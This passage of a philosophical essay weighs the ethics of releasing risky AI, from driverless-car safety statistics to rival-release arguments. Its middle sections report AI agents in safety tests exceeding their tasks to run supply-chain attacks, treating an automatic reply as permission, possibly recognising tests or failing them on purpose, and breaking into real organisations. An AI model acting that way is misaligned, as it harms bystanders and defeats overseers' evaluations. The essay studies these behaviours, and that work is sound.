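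Rüger sees no reason why ignorance should make this much difference. He imagines a villain who holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose which boxes he shoots at. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, the hostage inside dies. If he shoots at the other 25, their thicker glass stops the bullets but cracks and disfigures the hostages, leaving each with a life worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the ordinary box, under contractualism you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, shooting at the ordinary box gives each hostage a slightly better prospect, with an expected value of about 9.62 rather than 9.52, so under the ex ante view you should let somebody die.

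*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by the objective risk instead of the risk based on the evidence. The residents with the unusual walk would then have a complaint about a 1 in 100 chance of death, whether or not anyone had found the fault. This fits the glass boxes case better, but a developer cannot act on risks that no reasonable test would reveal. The evidence-based view avoids part of the problem if the developer's evidence includes whatever reasonable testing would have found. She then can't make a release easier to justify by choosing not to find out whom her software fails to detect. Frick seems to accept a similar limit. According to Rüger, he would let doctors use a vaccine without first identifying the children it will fail, but only if the test would cost more than anyone could justifiably expect them to spend.

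### What consent and compensation can repair

Passengers who choose the AI driver accept its risks, at least if they have another way to travel. A commuter who lives far from a railway station has little choice once the AI does all the driving in the city. Pedestrians have even less choice, and the developer could never ask all of them for consent. If the release required every pedestrian's consent, any one of them could block it, and the same rule would let any one of them block human driving too.

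Simpson and Müller rely on what people would have reason to accept, and ask why A's civilians would not reasonably agree to robots that make them safer. Some people might prefer a higher risk of being killed by a human to a lower risk of being killed by a machine. Simpson and Müller take this seriously but expect the horror of death by machine to fade, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout tills. This doesn't help anyone who feels the horror now. Still, a pedestrian who would rather face a 1 in 20,000 risk from human drivers than a 1 in 32,000 risk from software is choosing for her neighbours too, and they have good reason to object if more of them die as a result.

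Compensation can help injured people more than consent can, but its timing matters. Endörfer imagines ten million people living under flight paths, each with a 1 in 1 million lifetime chance of being hit by debris. One of them, an Amish farmer named Jeb, loses an arm. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. An airline could pay that sum to each victim after the injury, or pay all ten million people $0.50 each in advance and nothing afterwards. Both schemes have the same expected value for each person, so a risk-neutral person has no reason beforehand to prefer the first. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualism therefore cannot explain why Jeb is owed more than 50 cents, a result he calls callous.

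Defenders of the ex ante view might answer that people dislike risk and would rather be insured. Endörfer replies that people would still accept a large enough payment in advance instead, and Jeb would still get nothing after the accident. Defenders might also appeal to a general duty to help the injured. If that duty only requires getting Jeb to hospital, he remains far worse off than he needs to be. If it requires enough help to make up for his loss, the ex post view could permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage.

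The same two schemes are possible in the city. At $10 million a death, compensation for the 25 pedestrians the uncapped AI driver kills each year would total $250 million. The developer could pay that to the bereaved families or give each resident $312.50 in advance. Only the first scheme would give the family of the woman in the dark coat anything close to what they seem to be owed. Neither would compensate the woman herself, because full compensation leaves a person no worse off than she would otherwise have been, and no payment can do that for the dead. For the same reason, the lamp-seller cannot make his sales permissible by promising to pay his neighbours' families.

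Compensation can also prevent deaths if the developer must pay it whether or not she was at fault. Simpson and Müller note that the law might reasonably demand perfect reliability even where morality does not, because of the incentive this gives manufacturers. A developer who owed $10 million for every pedestrian her cars killed would save $100 million a year by fitting the speed cap. If she also owed $10 million for every occupant killed, the two extra occupant deaths would reduce the saving to $80 million.

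## How well the remaining risk can be known

A developer who sets aside $250 million a year for the families of 25 pedestrians assumes the number will be about 25. In the invented city she can read that number off a table, but a real developer has to estimate the residual risk before release, and premise 4 requires the estimate to be good enough to justify risking people's lives.

### The rule of three

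Suppose a system completes *n* independent trials without harming anyone. If each trial has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of this clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. A system that harms nobody in 1,000 trials could still have a risk of up to about 3 in 1,000 per trial, and ruling out a risk above one in a million takes 3 million trials without harm.

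The developer has only one week of test data. Even if her AI driver did all the city's driving that week and killed nobody, under the rule its true average could be as high as 3 deaths a week, or 156 a year, compared with 100 a year for human drivers.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this calculation for driverless cars. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years. If the fleet killed one person, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles. The required distance has changed little since then, because *Risk Assessment of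 Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, with no improvement.

Good systems often fail a test that demands a clean record. To pass such a test and show that it beats human drivers, the developer's AI driver must complete 3% of the city's yearly driving without a death. If it would kill 35 people a year, it kills about one person on average in that much driving and has only a 35% chance of passing. A longer trial that allows some deaths would work better. If the trial covers 10.5% of a year's driving and she accepts up to five deaths, a car as dangerous as human drivers passes about 5% of the time and hers passes about 83% of the time. On average, hers kills between three and four people during the trial.

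Choosing between two AI drivers requires data from far more driving. She would need about six years of the whole city's driving from each version to have an 80% chance of confirming, from deaths alone, that the speed cap saves eight lives a year. The better version would be released long before then, so she has to rely on indirect evidence for premise 1, such as the physics of braking and data on nonfatal injury crashes, which are much more common.

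### Waymo's record

The self-driving car company Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. It drove those miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

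| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An injury and a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

Some of the counts follow from Waymo's percentages. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its own crash rates. They account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not for a badly chosen comparison group.

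Waymo takes its figures for human drivers from police reports and official mileage estimates. It includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. About a third of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for injuries to account for them, but it doesn't raise the figure for serious injuries. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the five cities get hardly any snow.

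One objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A council that could easily stop drunk driving would need a comparison with sober drivers, but nobody has reliable mileage data for them. The age of the cars seems to matter less. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Another objection is that driverless taxis often travel with nobody inside to be hurt. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is sitting behind them, and crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

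A crash rate per mile also doesn't show how many of those miles replaced human driving. On Waymo's figures, injury crashes fall overall if at least 18% of its miles replaced human driving, which seems a safe assumption for a taxi service.

Most of this is the company's own analysis. The newest peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the present total. Waymo's current figures use the same methods. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, which Waymo lists among its research partners. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to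 the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

The IIHS figures vary by city. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The mileage data came from Waymo, which publishes it voluntarily, so the check isn't fully independent.

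The mix of crash types has changed too. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction that Kusano and colleagues found was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In Waymo's current figures, rear-end crashes causing injury fell by only 48%. They make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's. The AI driver in the invented city shifts deaths towards pedestrians. In Waymo's record, injuries to pedestrians fell by more than injuries in general, so the mix of people hurt has also changed, but in the opposite direction.

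This evidence doesn't establish how many people driverless cars kill. Waymo counts deaths under "serious injury or worse" and doesn't report them separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only three or four deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would barely be distinguishable from human driving. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but a car could in principle avoid most serious crashes and still have a rare fault that kills whenever it occurs.

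### A small risk and a risk nobody has seen

Waymo reports no crashes with a serious injury or death in three of its five areas and lists each as a 100% reduction. Under the rule of three, the upper limit on the true rate of such crashes is different in each of those three areas.

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Human rate per million miles | Upper bound for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
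| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The Los Angeles record rules out a serious-crash rate close to that of human drivers. The cars have had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without one, and the record there is compatible with a rate one and a half times as high as theirs. The other cities give good reason to think that the cars are safe in Atlanta too, though Atlanta's own record adds little to that evidence.

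People easily confuse a risk measured to be small with one that nobody has observed yet. Suppose one model of self-driving car has killed 30 people over 10 billion miles, and a new model has killed nobody over 10 million. The first model's death rate is almost certainly between 0.2 and 0.43 per 100 million miles, well below the rate for human drivers. The second's could be as high as 30, about 27 times the human rate. A careful regulator would want to know much more about the second model, even though its record of no deaths looks better.

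The upper bound is a poor estimate of the likely rate, because it is high for any new product with little track record, even a safe one. The developer's best estimate should also draw on what she knows about the design, how earlier versions behaved and how the car does in simulation. But if most of her confidence comes from this other evidence, she shouldn't present the clean record as the main reason for it.

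The rule also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions, as is common in vehicle safety research, so its safety record applies to the newest version only if no update made the software less safe. Trips made before a faulty update provide no evidence about the fault. Because every car has the same fault after the update, a million later trips are closer to one independent trial than to a million.

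### Why general-purpose models are harder to assess

A general-purpose model has no natural unit of exposure comparable to the mile in driving, and its harms are harder to recognise than those of driving. Confirming the earlier example's 1 in 10 million chance of a chatbot causing a death per conversation would take 30 million conversations without a failure. Nobody dies in a test conversation, so someone would have to judge whether each answer could have led to a death. Checking the 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic in the same way would take 30,000 separate releases.

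The test conversations would also have to resemble the real ones, and developers can't know in advance what people will ask. The same model may be used to draft letters and to run commands on a hospital's computers. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that reliability never belongs to a system alone, so we should ask whether a system is reliable for a particular task in the hands of a particular user. A rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory may jam often in a sandy desert, though less often for a marine who keeps it clean. An army can choose and train its users, but a developer who opens a chatbot to the public has to estimate the risk for anyone who might use it, including a teenager in crisis or a professional fraudster.

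Fraudsters make the risk even harder to estimate, because they don't choose their requests at random. Suppose one odd phrasing in a billion gets past a model's safeguards. Testers who try a million random requests will almost certainly miss it. But once somebody finds it and posts it online, thousands of people can use it the same day, on any copy of the model. The rule of three can't bound this risk, because it holds only when future requests resemble the tested ones.

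Users may also get more capability from a model than its testers did if they give it more computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports that standard tests cap how much computing power a model may use, and that raising the cap changes what it can do.

Some models can also tell when they are in a test. AISI calls this evaluation awareness and treats it as a key problem, because a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour. In one AISI experiment, an AI agent inside a closed test environment worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of a member of staff. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They also measured how well the models could distinguish a test from real use, because the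 better a model can do this, the less its behaviour in the simulation can be trusted as a guide to its behaviour in real use.

### The simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, illustrate both the value and the limitations of simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, before the model's public release, AISI gave it a security task in a simulation with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model went beyond its task and completed an attack on software that other programs depend on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to make the task's limits explicit, GPT-6 Astra still sometimes crossed them.

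The model often asked for permission before attacking. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

These results show that the model can carry out such attacks, and that under these conditions it sometimes does so unasked, more often than its predecessors did. The 29.2% rate is not an estimate of how often public use will end in an attack, because most people never give a model a task of this kind and the public version has the filters. Testing without the filters is still reasonable because it reveals how much they have to stop. If they blocked 99% of such attacks, about 3 in 1,000 runs of this task would still end in one. The 99% is hypothetical, and AISI's figures provide no basis for choosing it over 90% or 99.9%.

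AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation, which could bias the result in either direction. A model might behave better because it suspects that someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. AISI considers it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The summer's incidents lend this some support, since agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests. Because those were also tests, they don't show how often this would happen in public use, but they make it hard to dismiss the behaviour as play-acting.

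A later AISI test measured ability more than inclination. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, again with safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No human defenders were on duty, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, but AISI thought a larger budget or a human helper could improve the models' results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

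Good results need similar care. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, meaning it follows people's intentions more closely. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### How much testing a risk calls for

If developers had to keep testing until no doubt remained, they would never release anything. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) ask how much testing regulators may demand in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the European Commission's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, and EU law requires every demand for such evaluations to be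 suitable, necessary and balanced.

- A suitable evaluation provides real information about the risk. It should resemble actual conditions, detect meaningful differences between models, address a specific route to harm, and follow sound methods of measurement.
- An evaluation is necessary if no other is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes money and staff time, and also intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model.
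- A balanced evaluation does not cost clearly more than its information is worth, given how dangerous the model seems and how large the company is.

This applies a necessity and proportionality test to the evaluations themselves. The regulator has to justify them to the developer, who has to justify her product to the people it may hurt.

Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are worrying or unclear. They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval points the model to the code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, while success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and covers more of the attack, but it takes more effort to set up.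 CyberGym includes many more flaws and probably needs the most resources. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first, and the others only if the model does well on it.

The sequence saves much effort, but it relies on failure being good evidence that the model lacks the ability. A model that recognises a test might fail on purpose, and a tester with too small a budget might stop before the model succeeds. For advanced models, even the quick first test needs some check that the model is really trying.

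Mougan and colleagues would have evaluators keep testing until they have "sufficient confidence" in their estimate of the risk, a standard they link to the EU's precautionary principle. They admit that nobody yet has a method for deciding how much confidence is sufficient. One starting point is the rule of three, under which ruling out a risk one tenth as large takes ten times as many clean trials. If the harm is 50 times as severe, keeping the same limit on expected deaths takes 50 times as many. For the worst harms, the required number soon exceeds what a developer could run. More testing of the same kind is then pointless, and the developer has to limit what the system can do or who can use it.

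Mougan and colleagues also suggest considering how far a company's constraints are "self-inflicted". If a developer chooses to launch in three weeks, that deadline is a weak reason to call a four-week test too burdensome.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses, and the law has no single rule about which side that is. A British mine owner must show that the cost of a precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the risk, whereas in many American courts an injured person must show that a safer design existed. *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) describes a draft of the EU's AI Act under which a company using a system classed as high-risk could dispute the label, but had to show that the overall risk was not significant.

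It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the system best, can run the tests and profits from the release. If the public had to prove danger, a developer who never looked for it would be in the strongest position. The woman in the dark coat has no access to the vision software, so she cannot find out how often it mistakes a coat for a shadow.

The drawback is that human drivers never have to prove they are safe. If the developer needs three years to show that her car is safer, human drivers kill 300 people in the meantime. Giving the developer the burden of proof doesn't settle how much evidence she should need. That should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

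Suppose her tests leave two possibilities: the AI driver kills 35 people a year, or it has a hidden fault and kills 200. If every death counts equally, releasing it for a year is better than human driving as long as the chance of the good case is above about 61%. If each death the car causes counts twice as much as each death it prevents, that chance has to be above 91%, and at a weight of 2.5 it has to be above 97%. Anyone who thinks that causing deaths is much worse than failing to prevent them therefore has a reason to demand something close to the statisticians' 95%, which is otherwise only a convention.

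### Learning from a limited release

The developer could release the AI driver in only about a tenth of the city's cars for a year and stop at the sixth death. If the car has the hidden fault, the sixth death comes after about 15 weeks on average. Human drivers would have killed about three people over the same distance, so the trial causes about three extra deaths, compared with 100 in a year of full release. If the car is as good as she hopes, the trial itself saves six or seven lives.

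Pedestrians can still object that they are part of an experiment they never agreed to and can't leave, unlike volunteers in a drug trial. The best reply is that, if the evidence beforehand suggests the AI driver is no more dangerous to them than the human drivers it replaces, their safety isn't being sacrificed to get information for other people.

That reply works only if the developer has already learned what she can from simulations, closed tracks and cars with a human ready to take over. It is weaker if she runs the trial in one poor district and sells the finished product everywhere else, which she could avoid by spreading the cars across the city. The trial could also miss a danger to a small group. Only about one of the 1,000 residents whose way of walking confuses the software would die during the trial, so nobody would be likely to notice a pattern. The developer therefore needs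 to investigate each death closely as well as count the total.

If bystanders bear the risk, the public should at least get the evidence, but at present it often doesn't. American companies must report crashes involving their driverless cars, but according to IIHS they don't have to report how far the cars drove. IIHS found 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police involving cars from Cruise and 10 involving cars from Zoox, two other driverless car companies. Without mileage, it could not calculate a crash rate for either, so people outside the companies can't tell how much risk the cars posed to pedestrians.

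A limited release is less informative for general-purpose models. It can reveal frequent, visible harms, such as bad medical advice, in time to correct them. But vetted laboratories are unlikely to misuse a model, so a year without incidents there is little evidence of what the public would do. If the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, she can't withdraw them after people start dying. If the model helped someone cause an epidemic, the first evidence of that risk would be the epidemic itself.

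Even tests before release can affect bystanders. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine security evaluation in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters to see what they could do. The people affected had not agreed to take part, and unlike the city's pedestrians, they were not exposed to a smaller danger in place of a larger one. A closed test network would have protected them but made the test less realistic, so the testers have to satisfy premise 1 too.

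## When a developer expects its rivals to release

After this testing, a developer might have to admit that her general-purpose model would do more harm than good if nobody else were building one. She may still want to release it, arguing that other companies are about to finish models at least as dangerous and that one of them will release its model even if she holds back, so her restraint would protect nobody.

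The argument changes the baseline. The case for the AI driver compares it with human drivers, who would otherwise go on killing 100 people a year. The developer of the model compares it with her rivals' models instead, and argues that most of the harm would happen whether or not she released hers.

Philosophers have discussed this reasoning at least since Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). Glover observed that most people don't take "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously, yet find it hard to refute, especially if they judge acts only by their consequences. He treated it as one of several arguments about how little a single act matters. A developer who points to her rivals could also mean that her release adds little risk, that it takes the place of a worse product, or that it gives her influence over how safely other companies behave.

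### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that of existing or expected technology. If a model explains how to pick a lock and a thousand online videos already do, its marginal risk to homeowners is close to zero.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces this way of thinking about open models, whose weights anyone can download, to a policy brief. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a method. They define marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. An analyst has to specify the threat, estimate the existing risk and defences, and show how much risk the release would add. She then assesses how hard that added risk would be to defend against and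 states her assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found weak evidence of marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, though they expected this to change as models improved.

Their method mostly compares a release with technology that people can already use and anyone can check. A developer that points to its rivals is often comparing its model with models that nobody has released yet. That baseline is a forecast, and the developer making it profits if others believe it.

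Even if developers compare a new model only with existing technology, that baseline can rise with each release. Suppose each generation of models causes 10% more harm per year than the one before. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after eight generations the yearly harm has more than doubled.

Glover's best-known case shows why it is wrong to ignore small additions. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. In the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's lunch. In the second, each takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable one. By the same reasoning, a developer can't ignore a small addition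 to each person's risk, just as she can't ignore the chatbot's tiny risk per conversation.

This answers a developer who says that her addition is too small to matter, but not one who adds nothing, because a fraction of zero is still zero. Derek Parfit discussed that case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made any difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

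### Two firms and twelve deaths

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each have a model ready. If only one firm releases its model, that causes ten deaths a year, mostly because criminals misuse it. If both release, the total is twelve, because most criminals need only one model, and the second helps only those who couldn't get what they wanted from the first. Each release also saves four lives a year, whatever the other firm does.

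| Firms that release | Deaths caused per year | Lives saved per year | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Both | 12 | 8 | −4 |

Alder assumes Birch will release, so it counts two deaths against four lives saved and decides to release. Birch does the same calculation. Together they cause twelve deaths, but between them they counted only four.

One way to make the numbers add up is to average the deaths each firm adds over the two possible orders of release. The first firm to release adds ten deaths and the second adds two, so each firm's average is six. With six deaths caused and four lives saved, release fails the proportionality condition even if causing a death counts no more than preventing one.

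The averages add up correctly, but relying on them can lead to bad decisions. If Birch has already released its model and will not withdraw it, Alder's release adds only two deaths and saves four people. If Alder refuses because its average is six, two more people die than if it had released. Parfit's principle has the same difficulty, since Alder can no longer prevent the joint harm by doing its part.

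While both firms are still deciding, Alder has to estimate what Birch will do. If the chance that Birch releases is *q*, Alder's release adds 10 − 8*q* expected deaths. It saves more people than it kills only if *q* is above 75%. If a death caused counts twice as much as a death prevented, Alder would have to be certain that Birch will release.

The relevant probability is the chance that Birch will release *if Alder does not*. Suppose that Birch is certain to release if Alder does, but has only a 50% chance of releasing on its own. Alder's release then raises the expected number of deaths from five to twelve, an increase of seven. Afterwards, Alder could point to Birch's model on the market and claim that its own release added only two.

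The firms' motives also matter. When both care only about lives, Alder will want to hold back if it knows Birch will too, so they need only reassure each other. But if Alder values its profits more than saving six lives, it will release even when it is sure that Birch won't, and only a penalty would stop it.

### Whether rivals would carry on regardless

When American developers talk about rivals, they often mean Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American ones. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American labs have shown to work, and sometimes steal secrets. If American labs held new models back for another six months, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of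 new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

ChinaTalk's estimate is about who would be ahead, not how dangerous the Chinese models would be, and holding a model back doesn't stop a spy from stealing it. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a rival's progress depends partly on the releases that, according to the argument, make no difference. Chinese labs would then resemble a Birch that follows Alder. An American developer is probably underestimating her marginal risk if she assumes that these labs will release the same models on the same dates whatever she does.

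### Taking the place of a worse product

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who objects to chemical and biological weapons but needs a job. A laboratory that develops them offers him one. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the work much more zealously, so George could slow the research by joining it. Williams used the case against utilitarianism, which seems to imply that George obviously should take the job.

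A developer who thinks her model is safer than her rival's is in a similar position to George. But George keeps the other man out by taking the laboratory's only vacancy, whereas a market has room for both products. Suppose the rival's model has a million users and causes 20 deaths a year, and hers attracts a million users and causes ten. Total deaths fall from 20 to ten if all her users switched from the rival, but rise to 30 if none did. Her release saves lives only if more than half of her users would otherwise have used the rival's model. If the deaths she causes count twice as much as those she prevents, it only breaks even if all of them would have.

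The kind of harm matters even more. If a model's bad medical advice kills people, each patient who switches to a more accurate model is safer. But fraudsters and poisoners look for the model with the weakest safeguards, so a careful developer can attract nearly all the honest users without making the criminals' victims any safer. Drawing users away from less safe rivals is therefore a good reason to release a more accurate medical chatbot, but a poor reason to release a model whose main danger is misuse.

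### Buying influence over safety

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a version of the influence argument for his own company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that a careful company can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they imitate its good practices to compete for staff. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks her to tell the companies she turned down, and he says they soon become much more interested in it. He also admits to a "real tension", because a leading company has more influence but speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

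There is some evidence that companies copy each other in this way. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Altman was responding to a safety promise, though, not a new model. Anthropic probably got attention because its earlier models had made it important, so the influence of its promises is hard to separate from the influence of its models.

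The argument justifies the existence of a leading company much better than it justifies a particular dangerous release. Every release brings in money and prestige, so if a general appeal to influence were enough, it would justify every release. A developer who relies on it should say what this release will allow her to change that the last one did not, and what would show that she was wrong. If her model injures people, they will have been harmed to promote safety measures that other companies may never adopt.

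Refusing to release a system can also influence others. Glover thought that acts of moral independence help create a climate in which people feel less social pressure to conform. A company that holds back a finished model shows its rivals' employees that a developer can do this.

### When an agreement becomes an available alternative

If Alder and Birch both hold back, nobody dies. Neither firm can ensure that alone, but they could by agreement, which would be safer than anything either could do separately. As with the tramway, the option counts only if somebody would carry it out. But Alder can't reject an agreement as unavailable merely because nobody has signed one.

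An agreement becomes possible once Birch would accept it, each firm could check that the other was keeping to it, and a firm that cheated would lose more than it gained. If both firms cared only about lives, checking would be enough without a penalty for cheating.

Before that point, Alder can at least make an offer. Suppose it holds its model back for a month of talks while Birch's is already in use. Compared with releasing, the delay forgoes a net saving of two lives a year for one month, or about 0.17 lives. If the talks succeed and both firms stay off the market for a year, the agreement saves a net four lives. Trying is therefore worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 4%. A developer that justifies a release by pointing to its rivals, without having approached them, has not shown that premise 1 is true.

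A government has more options because it can bind both firms, whether or not they could have agreed. But its own rivals are other governments, and it may be in much the same position with them as Alder is with its rival.

### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

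*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps. First, each leading company would admit outside evaluators, who would check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei thinks the second will need government support because some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult.

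He gives two reasons for acting now. First, AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, which could progress faster than people's ability to control them. Second, the attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents convinced him that a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He argues that pausing made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers.

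Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs one of them, thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. If he is right, labs may find it easier to agree to limit releases than to limit research.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. Some critics suspected the plan was marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, and other critics wanted to stop the technology altogether.

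The Chinese objection has some merit. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei also wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States. China has less reason to accept an agreement that keeps it behind. The suspicion about marketing may also be fair, but it concerns whether to trust Anthropic's promises, and that trust would matter less with evaluators inside the company.

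Amodei's second essay, in November, called for legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and speed limits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. Anthropic began this short delay without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

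Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it suspended training of its most capable models even though this weakened its competitive position. It says it did not know whether other labs applied comparable standards, so it lacked the reassurance that is also missing in the two-firm case.

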